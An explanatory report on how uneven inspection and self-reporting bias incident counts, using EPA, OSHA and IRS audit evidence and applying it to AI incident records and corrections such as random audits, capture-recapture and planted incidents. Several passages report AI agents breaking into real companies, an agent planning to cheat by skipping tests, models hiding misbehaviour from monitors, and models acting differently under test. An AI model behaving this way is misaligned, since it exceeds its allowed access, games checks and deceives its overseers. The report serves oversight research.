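The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lower fines to encourage companies to look for their own violations. Under a 1995 policy, the agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it within 60 days. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations, and the EPA cited such figures as proof of success.

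*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the violations these companies had reported. It compared 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary cases from the same years.

| | Companies' own disclosures | Ordinary EPA enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

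The telephone company GTE, for example, accounted for 511 of the 600 violations listed in an EPA newsletter. It had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA's proposed fines, before any discount, suggest that the violations companies disclosed were also less serious.

These companies may not have been hiding their emissions. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or were part of a repeated pattern, which would account for some of the difference, and EPA inspectors may concentrate on emissions. But anyone who judged industry by its own disclosures would have concluded that its main problem was paperwork. AI developers' voluntary disclosures could be skewed in the same way, toward incidents that developers can admit without much harm to themselves. Several of the incidents they disclosed in 2026 were serious, including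 break-ins at real companies, but outsiders don't know what the developers left out.

Stronger legal protection for companies that audit themselves can increase pollution. Guerrero and Innes compared US states from 1989 to 2003, when many passed such protections. Laws that kept audit documents out of court or gave limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution.

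### Employers' injury logs

US employers log workplace injuries, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses their figures to choose which workplaces to inspect. This is probably the closest parallel to an AI developer whose logs determine how closely auditors examine it.

In late 1981 OSHA's inspectors began checking a plant's injury records on arrival before deciding whether to inspect the plant itself. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, employers with dangerous workplaces could avoid an inspection, or get a less complete one, because their records were inaccurate.

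*The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* compared changes in reported injury rates between states and industries that used the new procedure and those that didn't. Among 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected, reported rates fell by an estimated 5–14% where the procedure could apply.

A real drop in injuries could in principle explain this, but whether inspections reduce injuries is disputed. Ruser and Smith (1991) found no evidence that inspections, or the threat of them, reduced injuries. They again found signs of underreporting among plants that OSHA had not inspected, but not among those it had. The randomized study in California, however, did find fewer injuries after inspections.

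OSHA's program may therefore have made some employers' injury records less accurate and others' more accurate. Employers who could avoid an inspection by reporting fewer injuries seem to have reported fewer, while those whom inspectors visited kept more accurate records. The plants OSHA visited may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that how employers respond depends on whether inspectors check the records or simply rely on them.

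The estimated effect is also much smaller than in the invented example. If A and B's logging rates were 1 − 0.14 × inspection rate, their corrected figures would be 8.7 and 9.9, so A would look only about 11% safer. However, audits could affect AI developers' logs more strongly, because an incident in a developer's internal tests may have no outside witness, whereas an injured worker always knows about the injury.

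OSHA now chooses many of its inspections from annual summaries that employers submit online. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) sets out four lists of workplaces to inspect:

- those with high injury rates
- those whose rates were at least twice the national average in 2022 and have kept rising
- a random sample of those with low rates, to check whether the figures are reliable
- a random sample of those that sent no figures, to discourage employers from staying silent to avoid inspection

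OSHA has good reason to worry about employers who don't report. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that employers submitted the required figures for only 35% of workplaces for 2016, 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers who might not have reported, and mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. It cited 255 employers for failing to report between December 2017 and September 2019. Some employers may not have known about the requirement, but those who did were unlikely to be cited for ignoring it.

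In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces with injury rates just above an OSHA cutoff to those just below it, which were less likely to be inspected. They estimate that an inspection reduced recorded injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by 1.6 per 100 full-time workers. That could mean safer workplaces or less complete logs, and employers' own figures, unlike the compensation claims in the California study, can't distinguish the two.

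### Auditors who report what the client wants

Outside auditors do not solve the problem if their income depends on the company they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. An audit could cost as little as $200–300, and prices were often below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

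Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits and randomly assigned half of them to new rules. Under these rules:

- the plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random
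- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference was not simply due to the researchers picking better auditors.

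The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues infer that the plants knew the regulator would now get more reliable reports. Someone with only the auditors' reports could easily have missed this improvement, because more honest reporting raises recorded pollution even as actual pollution falls.

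The experiment changed all four rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Its auditors had also been falsifying results, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. But evaluators also depend on developers, often for access rather than money. At OpenAI, for example, the agreed scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack excluded some of the agents' earlier and later behavior.

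An AI audit can be easier to check than a factory audit because a second evaluator can run the same model on the same test and compare the results, even months later, if the developer still provides the model. It is harder to check when it covers real use and the developer has deleted the transcripts, because the second evaluator then has no record of that use to examine.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

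Laws on AI incidents give developers a deadline for reporting, but the developer's own knowledge usually starts the clock.

| Law | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | In the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
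| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Usually no later than 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases | The provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Taken on its own, such a rule rewards not discovering incidents, because a developer that never looks for them may never have a deadline to meet.

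Even a developer that looks for incidents can take months to find one. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. If SB 53 had applied to the break-in, a report two weeks after the discovery would have been on time, even though the incident was about seven months old.

The definition of an incident gives the developer further discretion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control of a model among the critical safety incidents, but only if it results in injury or major property damage. It also lists cases where a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, somebody has to decide whether it was evading safeguards or had misunderstood the task, and the developer usually has the evidence. Google made a similar judgment when it decided that its model's three break-ins did not warrant disclosure.

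Other rules give developers less reason to avoid monitoring. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also lets members of the public report incidents, so a developer that doesn't monitor for them may first hear of one from the state. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. New York's "reasonable belief" test would prevent a developer from ignoring clear warning signs, such as OpenAI's alert about agents using a message board in June 2026, just because nobody had confirmed an incident. But the test would not affect a developer that had no alerts because it had no monitoring.

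The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems because it also regulates monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires them to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A provider that knows nothing about how its system performs may therefore already have broken the law. But six months is fairly short. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after that time, it would probably have lost the evidence of the January break-in before anyone found it.

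California also tries to make reporting less risky for developers. They can submit reports confidentially through the state's portal, and the annual report to the legislature and governor contains only anonymized totals. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, this should encourage developers to report. But the public can't use these totals to compare developers or to check whether one with a good record simply discovers few incidents.

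Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page justifies mandatory reporting by noting that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". The law makes reports more consistent, but whether they are sufficient depends on what developers look for and keep.

### When scrutiny improves the records

Many companies have reasons to keep good records of their failures, although the literature on incentives can make it seem that every company would prefer not to know about them. Engineers need the records to fix a product, and customers may ask for evidence that it is safe. McGregor believes that AI products are generally getting safer and argues that incident reporting is the best way for companies to prove it. A company that expects its failure rate to fall has good reason to start measuring early, because it needs an earlier figure to show an improvement.

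Disclosure can also spread between companies. After GTE reported its batteries, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements with the EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities. Most were again failures to report, but nearly all would have been missing from the records if the companies had stayed silent. Anthropic likewise first searched for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one.

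Reporting can be close to complete when people have little to fear from it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff submit 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. But pilots who report these collisions are rarely admitting a mistake, so AI developers would probably report a smaller share of incidents that were their own fault.

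Wei and Heim also note that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Aviation has separate reporting channels for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other groups, but AI has few equivalents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow in scope and the companies' use of it as unclear.

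### What AI developers keep

Even extensive logs can lack what an investigator needs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and the companies that deploy their agents keep information for investigators and provide it on request, including logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, because this can contain sensitive information.

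An agent's reasoning can show what an ordinary activity log would leave out. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. A log of its actions might have shown only that the tests did not run, which could have been an accident.

However, training can make this evidence less useful. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that if developers penalize a model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to hide its bad behavior. A developer that used its logs to correct the model in this way could end up with less informative logs, even if it kept them all. Police records have no obvious equivalent, because burglars may learn to avoid patrols but don't write the police reports.

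Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep fewer records. Transcripts of real conversations contain details of medical problems, business secrets and other private matters, and customers may insist that the developer delete them. A low logging rate is therefore not evidence that a developer is hiding something, but it biases comparisons the same way whatever the reason.

### Which way do AI developers respond?

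Nobody has measured how AI developers' logging changes with inspection. That would require knowing how many incidents left no usable trace, and those incidents are missing from the logs.

The known cases mostly suggest that scrutiny improves record-keeping. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced an internal reporting process and widened its monitoring, while Anthropic searched its old transcripts and published what it found. If these changes also led the companies to keep more usable traces, they resemble the last row of the invented example, in which inspection improves logging and the more inspected developer looks more dangerous than it is.

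But these developers were responding to a scandal already public, when keeping quiet would have looked worse than searching. They are also the ones that chose to publish. A developer that reacted to the same events by shortening its storage period or ending its reports on near misses would have had no reason to announce it.

Lawsuits could also give developers a reason to log less. California's attorney general cited 80 known incidents in the case against OpenAI, and other developers may conclude that a shorter list would have been safer. US courts can penalize a company for destroying relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but companies have no general duty to create records in case somebody sues. The legal risk therefore discourages last-minute deletion much more than it discourages never keeping logs.

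For now, comparing OpenAI with a rarely audited developer probably exaggerates OpenAI's relative danger, even after adjusting for inspection. That could change if courts and regulators punish developers mainly for what is in their logs. The adjusted figures would then start to favor heavily inspected developers that keep poor logs, and the published counts would not show the change.

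## How can the bias be measured or removed?

An incident can be missing from the data because nobody inspected the system, the inspectors overlooked the incident, or the developer kept no record of it. No single correction works for all three. Unequal inspection is the easiest to correct for, if somebody recorded how much each system was inspected.

### Weighting records by the inspection rate

Ensign and colleagues repaired their urn model of police patrols by throwing records away. After each discovered crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the record only if that ball belongs to the other area. If A has 90% of the balls, and therefore gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A but only 10% of those discovered in B. A's chance of gaining a record on a given day is then

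A's share of patrols × A's crime rate × B's share of patrols

B's chance is the same product, with B's crime rate in place of A's. The patrol shares therefore cancel, and new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officers make 100 patrols in two areas with the same crime rate.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of discovering a crime per patrol | 20% | 20% |
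| Expected discoveries | 18 | 2 |
| Left after discarding 90% in A and 10% in B | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discoveries ÷ share of patrols | 20 | 20 |

Discarding leaves fewer than four of the 20 records. The last row gets the same balance without losing any, by giving each record a weight. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson weighting, after a 1952 paper, and use it when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample:

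estimated total = the sum, over recorded incidents, of 1 ÷ the chance that an inspector examined that case

With this correction, the urn model in the Oakland simulations settled near the correct shares instead of assigning every patrol to one area. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the records they fed into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. Its forecasts then fluctuated around the correct shares but remained noisy.

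Ensign and colleagues filter only the crimes that patrols discover, not those that residents report. A resident's call doesn't depend on a patrol, so discarding it because officers often visit the area would introduce a new bias. Applying the same filter to an AI incident database would first require labeling each record as discovered or reported.

The weights cannot help with a system that nobody inspects, because there are no records to multiply. They also work badly when inspection is rare. In the example, ten patrols in B have an 11% chance of discovering nothing, which would make B look free of crime. The correction also assumes that an inspection is equally likely to reveal a problem everywhere. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries do not track the true crime rate. For AI, an hour spent questioning a public chatbot will probably reveal more than an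 hour spent on a bank's credit model that the auditor can only partly see.

### Why more targeted audits do not help

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that audits won't average out the bias, however many there are. They consider a company that wants to know which of several customer-service systems is best. A language model scores every conversation from 0 to 1, and people audit some of them to find the true score.

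In one example, people audit every conversation that the language model scores above 0.5 and only a small fraction of the rest. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are exactly right, so the true average is 0.5. But most of the audited conversations score above 0.5, so the audited average approaches 0.75 as the audit rate for the rest approaches zero. Auditing ten times as many conversations by the same rule would make the estimate look more precise without reducing its bias.

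The rule can also reverse a ranking. Ao and colleagues add a second system whose low-scoring conversations are perfect and whose high-scoring ones are worse than they look. Its true average is 0.625. The table shows the results of their formulas at several audit rates.

| Audit rate for low-scoring conversations | System 1, average of audited cases | System 2, average of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
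| 100% | 0.50 (correct) | 0.63 (correct) |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Almost zero | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The better system already looks worse when people audit half of the low-scoring conversations. To correct this, Ao and colleagues start from the average automated score and add an estimate of how far it is off:

corrected average = average automated score + average of (true score − automated score) ÷ audit probability

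The second average covers all conversations, and those without an audit count as zero. For System 2, the automated average is 0.5 and the expected correction is 0.125, which add up to the true average of 0.625.

This method requires every conversation to have a known, nonzero probability of being audited, which the company must set and log before anyone sees the audit's result. Very low probabilities make the estimate less reliable. If people audit 1% of some group, each audited conversation stands for 100, so one unusual case can change the estimate a lot.

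In a test on sorting customer-support tickets, the method picked the best language model in all 40 trials while cutting the cost of human audits by 90%. This is encouraging for common failures, but estimating how often a rare and serious incident happens is harder than choosing the best of several models. Automated scores alone would not be enough for either task. Ao and colleagues show that if scoring errors can differ between systems, any method that relies only on those scores will, in some cases, pick the wrong system at least half the time.

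### Random audits alongside targeted ones

Tax authorities have faced this problem for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants to audit people who owe a lot of unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. Most of its audits are targeted to find those people. To make the estimate, its National Research Program audits a random sample of individual returns, divided into groups by income and other traits, and examiners check these returns almost line by line.

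Separating random audits from targeted ones also interrupts the feedback loop. The IRS uses random audits rather than targeted ones to train a main scoring model for choosing targets, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). A targeted audit that finds unpaid tax therefore doesn't raise the model's scores for similar people.

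Targeted audits can fall unevenly across racial groups. Rouse, in *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*, reports that Black taxpayers account for 21% of those who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but 43% of the audits of such claims. Anyone using these audits to count errors by race would first need to correct for that difference.

Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them back. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the approximate size of the sample over time:

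| Tax year | Returns in the random audit program |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2018 | 4,000 |
| 2021 | 4,000, of which 2,500 focused on higher-risk returns |

Only the other 1,500 returns in 2021 came from a sample in which every taxpayer had a chance of selection. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples make the national estimate less certain. For the earned income tax credit, the program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year and now includes fewer than 500. The IRS does choose the 1,500 well. It first sorts all returns into groups, partly by how likely they are to reveal kinds of error that recent audits have not covered, and then draws at random from each group.

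The pressure on random audits is unlikely to ease. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, and that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% from 2024 to 2025.

Henderson and colleagues, several of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because the true result of each was known. A program then chose 600 returns a year to audit and estimated the average unpaid tax. They repeated this with 20 different subsets of the data.

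| Method of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

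Adaptive bin sampling, a new method for choosing which tax returns to audit, predicts how much tax is underreported on each return and sorts the returns into bins of similar risk. It then repeatedly draws a bin, favoring riskier ones, and picks a return at random from that bin. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, so Horvitz-Thompson weights remove the bias. The method finds only about 5% less money than pure targeting.

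However, adaptive bin sampling's 0.4% error is an average over many runs, and a real agency gets only one. In a single run, adaptive bin sampling would usually be the least accurate of the three methods. Its typical error, which combines the average error with the spread between runs, is about 31%, compared with 19% for pure targeting and 10% for targeting with some random audits.

An agency can still have good reasons to prefer it to pure targeting. Its errors tend to cancel out over the years and shrink with more audits, whereas the error from pure targeting persists. Estimates from pure targeting also agree fairly well with one another, so they could easily seem more accurate than they are. Henderson and colleagues found that a different setting reduced the spread from 31% to 24.5%, at a cost of about $1 million in revenue over nine years.

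A mix of targeted and random audits seems a sensible start for AI auditors who have no legal duty to produce unbiased figures. Choosing about a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias of pure targeting by more than half. More audits then find nothing, but that matters less when the audit reviews a stored transcript than when it makes an honest taxpayer find old receipts.

Auditors who already have a targeted sample may not need to discard it. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) presents a method that keeps as many of the old audits as possible and adds new ones until the sample is representative in its known background traits. For AI, these might be product type, language and number of users. The method works only if those traits explain why the auditors chose the original cases. If they acted on unrecorded rumors about a particular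 model, adding more cases with the same traits would not remove the bias.

### Estimating what inspectors overlook

A random audit corrects for where inspectors look, but inspectors can still miss problems in what they inspect. Detection-controlled estimation tries to measure how much they miss from differences between inspectors. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied it to more than a thousand inspections of commercial reactors. The model allowed for some inspectors detecting more violations than others, and for violations persisting from one inspection to the next. AI flaws can also persist until a developer fixes them.

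Suppose three reviewers each read 1,000 randomly assigned transcripts from the same chatbot and find 20, 15 and 10 incidents (invented figures). The batches should contain similar numbers of incidents, so most of the difference probably comes from the reviewers, although some of it may be chance with numbers this small. If the reviewer who found 20 missed none, the true rate is 2% and the three together found 75% of the incidents, so an analyst would multiply their total by 1.33.

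But if the best reviewer misses half, the true rate is 4% and the multiplier is 2.67. The same data fit both cases, because the reviewers' counts depend only on a product:

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, acknowledges that differences between examiners are much easier to estimate than the share of evasion that all of them miss. Estimating that share requires assumptions about the shape of the statistical model. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, give the example of a manager who reports few violations of a company's code of conduct. That number alone doesn't necessarily show how good the monitoring was.

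Under the 1991 paper's assumptions, tax examiners found about half of all evasion, so total evasion was 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985. Feinstein could compare his results with an IRS estimate based largely on a separate 1976 check, in which examiners with additional records reviewed returns that others had already audited. The IRS put total unpaid tax in 1987 at $84.9 billion, and Feinstein put it at $83.7 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but the model also implied that examiners caught a smaller share of false deductions than of hidden income. That casts some doubt on the model, because deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to catch.

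The IRS still uses the technique, which raised its estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For people who run their own businesses, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the adjusted estimate is too high or too low. It will be too low if every examiner misses some kind of evasion, and it may be too high if the examiners who find the most are sometimes wrong.

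A recent IRS pilot suggests that comparing similar examiners can miss many problems. Two teams separately reviewed the returns of people with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits generally found different problems. For AI, this is a reason to use reviewers with different methods, such as a security engineer, a clinician and a monitoring model, instead of three copies of the same monitor. Feinstein's model assumes that examiners never find evasion where there is none, so false alarms need separate treatment.

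### Overlapping databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can use two incident databases in place of two catches:

estimated total = incidents in the first × incidents in the second ÷ incidents in both

Suppose that database A lists 200 incidents from one year, database B lists 150, and 60 appear in both (invented figures). B lists 60 of A's 200, or 30%. If B also lists 30% of all incidents, the total is 500. The two databases together list 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

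This assumes that an incident's presence in A doesn't make it more likely to appear in B. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably break that assumption, because they share many news sources. Both include incidents that are reported worldwide and miss those that no outlet covers. Another invented example shows how much this matters even if the databases never copy from each other.

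| | Famous incidents | Obscure incidents | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each database records an incident | 80% | 5% | – |
| Expected in each database | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Expected in both | 64 | 2.25 | 66.25 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 100 | 900 | 236 |

Pooling all the incidents gives an estimate of 236, less than a quarter of the true number. Estimating the famous and obscure incidents separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for the obscure ones depends on an overlap of about two incidents. That overlap could easily be zero by chance, in which case the formula would give no estimate. With three or more databases, analysts can also model some, but not all, of the dependence between them.

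Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the analyst in the first example recognizes only 40 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. The databases must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, or the overlap will be too small for reasons unrelated to missed cases.

Capture-recapture would work better with lists from largely independent sources, such as a developer's internal log and complaints from users. It cannot count incidents that neither source could record, such as a loan rejection that neither the applicant nor the bank recognizes as wrongful.

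### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst who doubts all these assumptions can give a range. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with missing outcomes, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, name them among the methods suited to AI incident databases. In the simplest version, auditors examine a share c of all conversations and find harm in a fraction r of those. The overall rate of harm must then lie between

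c × r, if none of the other conversations were harmful, and c × r + (1 − c), if all of them were

If auditors examine 90% of conversations and find harm in 2% of them, the overall rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. If they examine only 10% and again find harm in 2% of them, the overall rate is between 0.2% and 90.2%, a range that is nearly useless. The width of the range always equals the share of conversations that nobody examined.

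If auditors pick suspicious conversations, we can reasonably assume that the rest are no more harmful on average. The rate for all conversations is then at most 2%, which narrows the second range considerably, to 0.2–2%. This assumption fails if auditors look for the wrong problems, such as insults when the model is giving bad medical advice.

Bounds can also show what a ranking depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that developer A has 30 incidents on record and that up to half of its incidents are missing. A's true number is then between 30 and 60. Developer B has five on record, with between 50% and 90% missing, so its true number is between 10 and 50. The ranges overlap, so the analyst can't tell which developer has more incidents. If an outside check showed that at most 80% of B's incidents were missing, B would have no more than 25, and A would clearly have more. The analyst would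 therefore have reason to pay for a check of B's records rather than another audit of A.

### Planting incidents

The chance of detection is easiest to measure when the number of incidents is known, which an auditor can arrange by planting some. Suppose the auditor inserts 50 realistic transcripts of misbehavior among a developer's stored conversations without telling the reviewers, and the reviewers flag 20 of them. Their detection rate is about 40%, so if they also flagged 30 real incidents, the estimated total of real incidents is 75. With only 50 planted transcripts, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, and the total from about 55 to 110.

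The result applies only to incidents like those the auditor planted. If the fakes are crude, reviewers will seem better at finding incidents than they are, and the auditor can't plant kinds of failure that no one has thought of. Reviewers may also behave differently if they expect a test, as AI models sometimes do.

Where an auditor plants fake incidents determines what the audit tests. Fakes inserted into stored transcripts test only the reviewers. A test agent that misbehaves while the system is running also tests whether the developer keeps a record of it, and a complaint from a test customer shows whether support staff pass complaints on. Planting false stories in a public database would corrupt it, so researchers could instead take real incidents from an independent source, such as court filings, and count how many the database already contains.

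### What software makes easier

The IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice, which is one reason it struggles to check how much its examiners miss. But AI auditors can test the same version of a model on the same task hundreds of times, as AISI did with 475 runs per model. If a model cheats in 10% of runs, 475 independent runs are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Two teams can also read the same transcripts, so differences in their findings can't come from having different cases.

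Repeated tests measure behavior on the chosen tasks. For real use, developers can draw stored conversations at random, which is far cheaper than drawing random streets or factories. A monitor can do most of the reading. Suppose it reads a million conversations and flags 1,000, and staff confirm 80 of those as incidents. They then read a random 10,000 of the conversations it didn't flag and find one more incident. That one represents about 100, so the estimated total is 180. With a single find, however, the number that the monitor missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 560. (These figures are invented.)

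Random samples are poorly suited to very rare incidents. Anthropic's largest search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts for closer review. If people read a random 10,000 of the remaining 472 million and found no break-ins, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 140,000 transcripts with a break-in. If only four were hidden there, people would have to read more than half of the 472 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For such incidents, a targeted search is the only practical way to find cases, and planted transcripts are a better way than random samples to measure how many it misses.

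### When developers change what they log

Several of these remedies fail if inspection changes how much developers log. In the earlier example of two developers with ten incidents each, the heavily inspected one logged 28% of its incidents and the other 92%. Weighting by the inspection rate gave estimates of 2.8 and 9.2 incidents instead of ten each. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that companies found ways to reduce their own "inspectability" to environmental inspectors, so a similar response from AI developers is realistic.

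Planted incidents could correct the bias in the example if they entered before the logging step. Auditors examine 90% of the first developer's activity, and 28% of its incidents are logged, so on average they would find 25.2% of the incidents planted there. They examine 10% of the second developer's activity, where 92% of incidents are logged, so they would find 9.2%. Dividing the expected records, 2.52 and 0.92, by these rates gives the correct count of ten incidents for each developer. The auditor needs to know only the product of the inspection and logging rates, not each rate separately.

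| Remedy | If heavily inspected developers log less |
|---|---|
| Weighting by inspection rate | Fails, because unlogged incidents have no record to weight |
| Random audits of stored logs | Fail for the same reason |
| Random tests that outsiders run themselves | Still work, but measure tests rather than real use |
| Detection-controlled estimation | Fails if all inspectors read the same logs |
| Capture-recapture | Can still work if one list comes from victims or users |
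| Bounds | Still work if the range allows for unlogged incidents, but become wider |
| Planted incidents | Still work if they pass through the normal logging step and the developer cannot recognize them |

Better records of inspection would make most of these methods possible. For each audit, the inspector would need to record the model version, the number of runs or transcripts inspected, the method and probability of selecting them, and the search tool used. The records would also need to include audits that found nothing, because an analyst who sees only successful searches cannot calculate a rate.

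A minimum logging rule would limit how many incidents can go missing. If a developer had to keep usable traces of at least 80% of incidents and somebody checked that it did, the true number could be at most 1.25 times the number in the logs. Planting incidents would be one way to check. Independent access would supply evidence that the developer's logging decisions cannot affect, such as outsiders' own test runs or logs kept by the developer's business customers. For example, Hugging Face itself detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

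### What companies and regulators did in 2026

By late 2026, some companies and public bodies were using parts of these methods. OpenAI doesn't need sampling weights for the training runs and evaluations that it monitors in full, but it still needs to know how much its monitors miss. METR's tests of OpenAI's monitoring system addressed this problem and revealed gaps, but finding ways around a monitor doesn't measure the share of real incidents that it catches.

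AISI's repeated runs allow a fair comparison among the models it tests, but they don't correct for which models it chooses to test. Kumar and colleagues came closest to weighting when they adjusted their registry's harm figures for the mix of sources, but this adjustment can't account for incidents that no source published.

AI regulators could follow the example of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, which randomly samples low-injury and non-reporting workplaces. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it sets no minimum for the share of incidents that leave a usable trace.

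California could in principle try capture-recapture by checking how many incidents appear both in developers' reports under SB 53 and in reports from the public. Outsiders cannot do this because they see only anonymized totals. The overlap will probably be too small for a useful estimate, since the law covers only the most serious incidents at a handful of companies.
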